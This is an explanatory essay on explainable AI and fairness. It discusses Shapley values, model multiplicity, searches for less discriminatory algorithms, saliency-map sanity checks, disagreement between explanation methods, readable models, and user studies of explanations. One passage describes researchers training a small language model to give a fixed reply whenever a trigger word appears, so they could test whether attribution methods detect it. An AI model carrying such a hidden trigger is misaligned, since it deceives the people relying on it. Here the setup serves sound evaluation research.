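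Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. An applicant at 3 who is considering moving to 4 needs the score at 4, which the lender can get in one run. Broader questions take more runs. Suppose a model's output can never change faster than its inputs, and an analyst wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect with a probability above 90% and would never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, one feature would take five runs. A lender can easily run its model 20,000 times, but an outsider usually isn't allowed to.

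*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a guarantor, and also everyone without debts. If an applicant has both a guarantor and debts, the guarantor secures the approval and the debts are irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally common, the debts still get a Shapley value of −1/8, compared with +3/8 for the guarantor. The paper proves that in larger yes-or-no models an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. Defenders of Shapley values could fairly reply that debts do count against people without guarantors, but that doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what secured the loan.

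### Correlated features

As the postcode example showed, Shapley values for correlated features depend on whether the software fills in missing values using data from everybody or only from similar people. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 because both options cause problems.

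If the software draws values from everybody, it will create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contains no such people, so the model's scores for them may be meaningless, but those scores still affect the explanation.

If the software draws from similar people, someone has to estimate how all the features vary together, and the Shapley values also depend on which features are counted. The refused loan applicant had values of −0.275 for a short history and −0.125 for high debt. Suppose the lender's records contain the debt twice, under two names. Knowing one copy means knowing the other, so the score for each combination stays the same. But the shortfall is now divided among three features, and the values become −0.30 for history and −0.05 for each copy of the debt. History now looks more important and debt less important, even when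 its two copies are added together, although the model treats every applicant as before. Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of two such features were a sensitive trait and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

Some difficulties remain even when features are independent. If a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, an applicant with values of 10 and 0.1 scores 1, and each feature gets 0.5, just as it would if both values were 1. The baseline can also be a problem, because it is usually the average score, which no possible applicant may actually receive.

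Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied to this criticism in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had earlier introduced SHAP. The four argue that having two versions is not a flaw, because each suits a different purpose. Drawing from everybody describes the model, which is what a refused applicant needs. A biologist looking for the genes behind a disease needs to know about patterns in the data, and drawing from similar people describes those.

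To test this, they trained a simple model on public loan data and had imaginary applicants replace their features with average values, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features using the version that draws from everybody. This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear formula that version's value for a feature is exactly the effect of moving the feature to its average.

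In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from health-survey data using a model that did not include body mass index. The version of the explanation that draws from similar people still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features such as waist size. They suggest using this to detect a model that relies on a sensitive trait through proxies, though they acknowledge that an analyst could also look for the correlations directly.

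The reply is convincing about correlation, although specialists still disagree about which version to prefer. According to Sarpong and Commey, one group of researchers recommends the version that draws from everybody for almost all purposes, while a second group recommends the other version for managing risk. But the reply does not resolve the case of the applicant at 3, because with a single feature the two versions are identical and both give +1.

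An analyst could also give a group of correlated features one shared attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate attributions cannot represent some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, and proposes grouped attributions as a solution.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. The employer can choose between two models.

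| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: qualified people rejected | 0 | 4 |
| Group A: unqualified people selected | 10 | 6 |
| Group B: qualified people rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Group B: unqualified people selected | 0 | 4 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |
| Selected from A and from B | 60 and 40 | 52 and 48 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Both models are right about 180 of the 200 people. But all of Model 1's mistakes favour group A, and its ratio is below the four-fifths mark. The models also disagree about at least 16 people.

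Model multiplicity occurs when many models are about equally accurate but decide individual cases differently. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, trace it to the many choices developers make after settling on a target variable, including the features, the training records, the type of model and the random numbers used to start training. They argue that more accurate models can disagree more if the extra accuracy comes from a more flexible formula that small changes in training can easily reshape. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data is finite, as all real data is.

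A developer who picks a model on accuracy alone therefore leaves its other properties to chance. An employer that wanted to exclude group B could also deliberately choose Model 1 and defend the choice by saying that the model is as accurate as any other.

### Which model's reasons count

An explanation of a decision describes the model that made it. Multiplicity makes such explanations less informative than they seem, because an equally good model might have had different reasons. Black and colleagues describe two credit models that make identical predictions for everyone in the data. One model's decisions are explained by gender, and the other's by income and tax payments. Both explanations could be faithful, since the models may calculate differently and disagree only about kinds of applicant who never appeared in the data. A lender using the first model would be basing its decisions on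 gender and a lender using the second would not, even if they approved the same people.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about this difficulty for rankings of features by importance. They assume that two features are so closely linked that some good models rely more on one and some rely more on the other. Under that assumption, no ranking can match each model, stay the same when the developer retrains, and always put one of the two features above the other. A ranking that always orders the two features and stays the same must put the same one higher for every model, so it will be wrong about the models that rely more on the other. They checked the proof with the proof-checking software Lean.

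Their example is a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model with different random numbers could change which of the two ranks as more important, and with it the main reason the lender gives for a refusal. The theorem is about importance across all applicants, but a refusal notice concerns one person, so the example is a plausible extension of the theorem, not a direct consequence. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

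They recommend averaging the attributions over 25 or more models and reporting a tie when features cannot be separated. This is sensible for a scientist studying what predicts default, but less suitable for a refused applicant, because one model refused the loan and the average also includes at least 24 models that were not used in the decision.

Even a perfect account of that one model does not answer Black and colleagues' question of why anyone should have to accept a refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved them. They mention a reply by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who think such arbitrariness is a problem only when every lender uses the same model and the same people are refused everywhere. That seems too lenient on a lender that never considered the alternatives. Black and colleagues want developers to decide in advance which properties matter besides accuracy,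 and to document and justify their choice. Applicants would then at least have a reason for the choice of model, which an explanation of the model's output cannot provide.

### Whether a fairer model exists

An employer using Model 1 could switch to Model 2 without losing any accuracy, which makes Model 2 the kind of less discriminatory alternative that is relevant under American law. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives are nearly always available. Unless a company already has the model with the smallest possible disparity, another model is about as accurate and has a smaller disparity. Finding the *least* discriminatory model is hard, but a company should usually be able to find a less discriminatory one with some effort. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Kim, Black and colleagues (2024) would therefore require a company defending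 a model with a disparate impact to show that it had made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model.

A company might object that its groups really do differ, so that equal selection must cost accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how costly false positives are. If group 1 has the higher share of qualified people, an equally useful model with no disparity exists exactly when the company's own model scores no higher than

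*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of each group that are qualified. In the call-centre example, 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would stay a year. With λ = 1, *U*\* is 1 − 1 × 0.20 = 0.80, which corresponds to classifying 90% of people correctly. Only a company whose model is more accurate than that can claim that equal selection would necessarily make the model worse. If the groups are equally qualified, *U*\* is 1 and no company can make that claim.

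The proof assumes that somebody knows who will stay, and it allows decisions to be partly random. It therefore refutes the claim that no fairer model could exist, but it does not show a company how to build one from real applications. Laufer and colleagues make this limitation clear.

They also considered the objection that searching for a less discriminatory model is too difficult. They proved that, even with full information about the population, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But in the same setting, a company can efficiently get as close as it likes to the least discriminatory model. A company can therefore use the difficulty to excuse missing a tiny improvement, but not a large one.

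A plaintiff has a different problem, because good results on past data do not prove that an alternative model works. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that selects exactly the qualified people in the company's old records and accepts everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and produces no disparity among the later applicants, but no employer could use it. A court therefore has to judge how a proposed model would perform on new people, for example by considering whether it is far more complicated than the company's own. If two models looked equally fair before use and results from later applicants show that one was fairer, it seems harsh to blame the company for choosing the other, though there is a good case for making it switch.

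### When to stop searching

Laufer and colleagues tried the simplest search, retraining a model up to 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest gap in selection rates. On a public dataset about income, this narrowed the gap on new data by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, but by one point or less for another. On a small German credit dataset, it made no significant difference. The version they kept often didn't have the smallest gap on new data. A company that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a fairer model, and a court should not treat that as evidence of bad faith.

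Critics in the lending industry complain that such a search could go on for ever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a rule for stopping. The company decides how much a reduction in disparity is worth compared with the cost of training another model, and stops when the expected gain no longer justifies the cost. It cannot know the expected gain, but it can calculate an upper limit. After *t* models (with *t* at least 2), the chance that the next one beats the best so far is, with 95% confidence, at most

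1 − ((*t* − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))

After 100 models this is about 7.4%. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, the next model can improve on it by at most 10 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.74 points. After 1,000 models the expected gain is at most about 0.1 points. The rule assumes that the company fixes its training procedure in advance and that each model is an independent draw from it. Because companies measure disparity on limited data, the rule also assumes that the part of a good result due to luck does not shrink as the search goes on.

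On public data about income, employment and mortgages, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional one brought an expected improvement of only hundredths of a percentage point. Training the study's roughly four million models would have cost about $165 in rented computing. But the samples had only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on a large lender's data to vary less and cost more.

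The law does not say how much a company should spend. According to Hays and colleagues, the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, and in 2023 that some extra cost would not be enough to rule out an alternative. With their method, a court can use the point at which a company stopped searching to estimate how little it valued reducing the disparity.

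To run such a search by a straightforward method, a plaintiff needs the company's trained model or a large part of its training data (*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, 2025).

The certificate a company gets when it stops retraining also covers only the training procedure it chose. An employer that trains a model on prejudiced ratings could retrain it a thousand times and prove that another attempt would hardly help, without ever discovering that predicting sales instead would have closed the gap. Likewise, repeatedly retraining the American health-care algorithm to predict cost would not have revealed how much a different label could narrow its disparity.

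## Tests of explanation methods and simpler models

Theorems do not establish how well explanation methods work on the models people train, so researchers have also tested the methods by experiment. Some have damaged a model on purpose and checked whether its explanation changes. Others have tested the methods on models built so that their workings are already known. The results are relevant to a rival proposal to use readable models for important decisions, without separate explanations.

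### Scrambling a network

Researchers used to judge saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a network, largely by eye. If a map traced the outline of a bird, that seemed good evidence that the network had recognised the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a trained model, draws much the same outline.

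They proposed a test in which the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers and the map is made again. The scrambled network cannot recognise birds, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change a good deal. They scrambled a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. They also scrambled smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

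When the team scrambled the network, the maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, which discards negative numbers while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network the team scrambled, as did a combination of Guided BackProp and GradCAM.

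The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison took account of signs. The method in effect multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible in the map. Suppose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 5 and 10, and a random network gives each a gradient of 1 or −1. One such network might produce 0, 0, 5 and 10, and another 0, 0, 5 and −10. These maps are identical if signs are ignored. In the experiment, the bird was still visible after the team scrambled several parts of the network, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost at once.

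In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as important, and the team warned that an analyst could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for genuine explanations.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

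Later work found that a method can pass or fail the scrambling test for reasons that have little to do with how well it explains a network.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images for earlier failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so the correct map for a trained network and a meaningless map for a random one may both mark it. They designed tasks in which only part of the picture mattered. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that came from a particular list. In the examples they show, Guided BackProp marked both photographs when the network was random and only the espresso after training, so it passed the check on this task.

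Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic fault in these checks. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would get an excellent score, because its map would be different every time. Gradients do well partly because they are noisy in deep networks. The checks also scramble the layers nearest the output first. If the early layers, which are still intact, do not respond to the grass in a photograph, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave out the grass both before and after scrambling.

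The team compared the scrambling test with one that changes the image instead of the network. They blurred patches of a photograph and checked whether the output changed most when the blurred patches were ones the map had marked as important. Guided BackProp clearly beat plain and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result in the scrambling test.

The test can still give reason to suspect a method whose maps hardly depend on the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to a method called SplitLRP and found a correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after scrambling a network's last three layers. Binder and colleagues' argument implies that this result is not conclusive, because the earlier layers were intact. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method's maps are faithful. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two existing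 methods pass by making the possible labels compete for each pixel, which may not have made the maps more faithful.

Nearly all of this work uses images. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text. A lender whose data is a table of incomes and debts should be at least as cautious about relying on them.

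### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

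Explanation methods can disagree on all of these points without any method being wrong. The call-centre formula added 0.05 for each year of experience and 0.004 for each typing mark, and subtracted 0.01 for each mile of commute. In this example, the applicant has four years of experience, a typing mark of 70 and a twelve-mile commute, while the average applicant has five years, a mark of 60 and ten miles.

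| Method | Experience | Typing | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.05 | +0.004 | −0.01 |
| Gradient times input | +0.20 | +0.28 | −0.12 |
| SHAP, against the average applicant | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

Each method ranks the three features in a different order. Experience has a positive gradient because more of it raises the score, but a negative SHAP value because this applicant has less than average. Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to mathematical choices of this kind. Anyone who has the formula can see why the numbers differ, but with a neural network, someone comparing two conflicting lists usually cannot tell whether the methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

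Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on public data, including a neural network that used seven features from the COMPAS records. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features. It was severe on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

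The the highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on photographs. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of the image and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

### How practitioners choose

The team also showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, people chose SHAP 67% of the time it was shown and gradient times input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Another 23% were essentially that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data.

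Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone who assumed that criminal record must matter most would have rejected that explanation.

In the paper's headline figure, 86% of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules or not knowing what to do. The figure comes from the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but the sample is too small to show how common each response is.

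One response is to look for agreement among explanation methods. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation does not depend on one technique, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Agreement rules out some errors specific to one method, but methods that share an assumption can be wrong in the same way, and training a model to produce agreement could make such errors harder to notice.

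### Models with a known answer

Comparing an explanation with the right answer would settle these disputes, but nobody knows the right answer for a real credit model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) therefore built small neural networks by hand, so that they knew exactly what each one computed. Every method they tested worked almost perfectly on a network that computed a weighted sum, like the call-centre formula. Most did worse when one feature could cancel the effect of another. For example, a patient's normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug for fever.

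On those cancelling features, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an average squared error of 0.055, while KernelSHAP, which estimates them by fitting a formula to altered copies of the case, had 0.470. Since both estimate the same values, most of the gap probably comes from poor estimation. The team also found that a popular software library handled one step of the DeepLIFT method incorrectly. Correcting it cut the method's error on one test from 62.9 to zero. A company could therefore give people wrong explanations because of a bug, and would be unlikely to find out without a known answer to check against.

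More encouragingly, attributions can expose a crude shortcut, such as relying on snow to recognise a wolf. When the team trained an image network on shapes against varied backgrounds, more than 90% of the attribution fell on the shape. When particular shapes usually came with particular backgrounds, the network learned to use the background, and the shape's share dropped to about half. The contrast was smaller for another type of network.

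The team also trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. For the version that did this most reliably, deleting parts of the prompt one at a time attributed the reply entirely to the trigger. LIME attributed 37% to it, KernelSHAP 13.5% and integrated gradients 4%. Deletion was the crudest method, but it did best because it directly measured what happens when the word is missing.

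Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated tables with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome, and trained neural networks on them. Depending on the table, SHAP gave between 16% and 50% of the credit to features that were pure noise, and LIME gave between 17% and 63%. However, the study judged the explanations against the formula that generated the data, not against what the networks had learned. On the two harder tables, the networks had fitted their training records perfectly, including the random errors, so they may have been using the noise features. If so, giving those features credit would accurately describe a bad model. Katakam was also promoting a new method, which did best on this measure. On two real datasets, including one on credit-card default, no method was clearly better than the rest at finding the features that mattered overall.

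*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) avoided this difficulty by taking the right answer from the trained model itself. For tabular data, the researchers lowered one feature by a single small step and recorded how the output changed. Gradients scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the right answer, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But this test was almost certain to favour gradients, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny change. For silhouettes of birds, the right answer was the effect of removing a part such as the beak or a wing, and no method scored above 0.38.

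The best method therefore depends partly on which change someone is asking about. A gradient could accurately estimate the effect of an extra £100 of income but be useless to an applicant who wants to know why a neighbour got the loan. A company can't easily defend a method by citing a good benchmark result unless the benchmark tested the kind of change the applicant is asking about.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 image networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights and found that, in most comparisons, explanations of the larger networks were no better. They scored each explanation against an outline drawn by people, such as a clinician's outline of an infected area on a chest X-ray. A low score could mean that the explanation was wrong, or that it correctly showed that the network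 had relied on the wrong part of the image.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using models that need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be the model itself. If an explanation is right nine times out of ten, a defendant cannot know whether it is right in their own case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an owner can also make a post-hoc explanation of a biased model show no sign of bias.

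The argument works best against methods like LIME, which approximate a model with a simpler one. It works less well against counterfactual explanations, because a statement like "You would have been approved with a longer credit history" can be exactly true of one decision without describing the rest of the model.

Rudin also needs to show that readable models predict well enough. The main example is the three-rule list for rearrest, built from the Broward County records. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

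Matching COMPAS's accuracy is a low standard. On ProPublica's figures for defendants of all races combined, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time. The comparison still counts against COMPAS, because a county that switched to the rule list would lose little accuracy and could publish the whole model. A defence lawyer could then see that the rule for 18-year-olds applies only to men, and object to it. The switch would not remove the conflict over error rates, which does not depend on the form of the model.

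Rudin expects such models to exist elsewhere because of model multiplicity. If a great many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. This is plausible for data in tables with meaningful columns, but not guaranteed, and somebody still has to find the simple model.

### The pneumonia model

In the best-known case of people finding a fault by reading a model, the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

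The asthma rule came from a separate program that learned readable rules. The researchers reasoned that the neural network had probably learned the same false lesson, perhaps along with others they could not see. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, even though it was less accurate.

Twenty years later, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that the loss might not have been necessary. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), they trained a model that adds up one curve per feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, on a dataset of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was clearly visible in the model, as were similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor could correct each pattern by changing the relevant term without changing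 the others.

Anyone who suspected the asthma problem could also have found it in the neural network by testing it on pairs of invented patients who differed only in asthma. With the readable model, nobody had to suspect the problem first, because the model lists every feature's effect and a doctor only has to check the list for something absurd. Checking the list would not help with the imaginary link to skin cancer.

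### Accuracy on tables, images and text

For tabular data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. In their study of disagreement between explanation methods, Krishna and colleagues trained four types of model and reported the accuracy of each.

| Model | COMPAS risk group | German credit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
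| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression, the only one of the four models that a person could read, did as well as the neural network on the first task and slightly better on the second. Each result is weak evidence on its own. The models in the first column predicted which risk group COMPAS had put people in, not whether they reoffended, and the credit test covered only 200 applicants, so one percentage point is two people.

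*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), a much larger comparison by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, similarly found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 public tabular datasets. Individual datasets can still be exceptions, especially where many features interact.

Images are harder because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader and no points card could list them. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, so a user can see, for example, that one bird's wing resembles another's. *This Looks Like That* (2018) reported a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on identifying birds. But a deep network still determines which wings count as alike, and nobody can read that part of the calculation.

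A list of word weights can sort spam, but no short formula can summarise a medical record or answer questions about a contract. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the model's output will change when somebody alters the input in certain ways, such as masking words, and if the model was trained on changes of that kind. This standard is useful because outsiders can test it, but it is much weaker than being able to read the calculation, which would still be far too long for anyone to follow.

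### Facing the trade-off

Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen share Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc explanations but are less optimistic that readable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), they argue that post-hoc explanations do not reveal the actual reasons for a decision, so people cannot use them to plan or to assign blame. A readable model reveals its reasons, but in medicine and elsewhere, choosing one may mean accepting worse predictions. Babic and Cohen want lawmakers to choose openly between readability and accuracy instead of requiring explanations that only appear to provide both.

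Choosing between a more accurate model and a readable one can have serious consequences. If a network misses 5% of tumours on a scan and the best readable model misses 8%, then among 10,000 patients with tumours the readable model would miss 300 more. Few patients would accept that for a model they could read. A lender whose readable model is as accurate as its neural network cannot use accuracy to justify choosing the network.

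Babic and Cohen's position is therefore compatible with one of Rudin's proposals, that an organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurately readable models perform the same task. Regulators could then see the difference in accuracy in each case, though they would have to check how the organisation measured it. Correcting the asthma term in the pneumonia model, for example, would have made it safer for patients but lowered its measured accuracy on the old records.

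## Experiments on people who are shown explanations

Doctors could find the asthma error in the pneumonia model because they understood the disease and could look through all the model's terms. A loan officer or a nurse usually has one case to decide and limited time. Researchers have tested whether people in that position decide better when they can see a model's workings or an explanation of its output.

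### Spotting the mistakes of a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, paid 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the call-centre formula. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions made the same predictions for ordinary flats.

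The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice flats, people with a model looked at twelve more. For each one, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual one, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. Yet on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On average, people would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its predictions.

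The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last flat, which was invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not, even though the formula should have helped them see that the prediction was too high. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, had the same result.

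The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the formula no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In a fourth, with 800 people, half got a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula stayed about 0.37 of a standard deviation closer to the inflated price than people who didn't, judging by the study's test statistics. The difference disappeared when people got the warning. For an even stranger flat, the difference was about 0.35 without the warning and 0.16 with it, which is small enough to be due to chance.

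These results limit Rudin's case for readable models without refuting it. The researchers designed the odd flats by reading the formula and noticing how much weight it gave to bathrooms, so reading a model in advance to find faults worked well. Having a readable model did not help laypeople while they estimated one price after another. A lender with a readable model would still need someone to inspect it beforehand and some way of alerting staff to unusual applicants.

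### Better judgement or readier acceptance

Explanations could improve people's decisions by helping them tell good advice from bad, or simply by persuading them to accept more advice, which helps if the advice is usually right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies reporting gains had used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study about spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate still, at 87%.

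Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the law school entrance exam. Some worked unaided, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that LIME identified as important. Each condition had about 100 people. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy that nobody could earn by always agreeing with the AI.

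On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommendation were right 88% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks, even when a person had written them.

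The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Accepting the AI's wrong advice is called over-reliance.

A made-up example shows how the effects can cancel out. An AI is right about 84 of 100 reviews. Someone who sees its confidence accepts 80 of the 84 correct recommendations and rejects 9 of the 16 wrong ones, and so gets 89 reviews right. With explanations, this person accepts 82 of the correct ones but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones, and gets 88 right. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the person accepted good and bad advice at the same rates, explanations would raise accuracy from about 93% to 95%. A study using the better AI would report that explanations help, although the person had become worse at rejecting bad advice.

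Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most of the reviews the AI got wrong were ones that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to distrust it after seeing such obvious mistakes.

People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. For beer reviews, some participants saw explanations written by a person, which also gave the opposing case when the AI was unsure. Of these participants, 70% said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

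### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

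Each clinician first diagnosed two cases unaided, and then six with predictions from an AI. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model's prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

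Adding the reported changes to the baseline gives these levels of accuracy.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound model improved it. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points lost, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2. The upper end of that interval is well over half of the loss, so the study does not show that heatmaps are useless against a biased model, but it makes it very unlikely that they can undo all the harm. The study also found no clear sign that explanations made bad advice more persuasive, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

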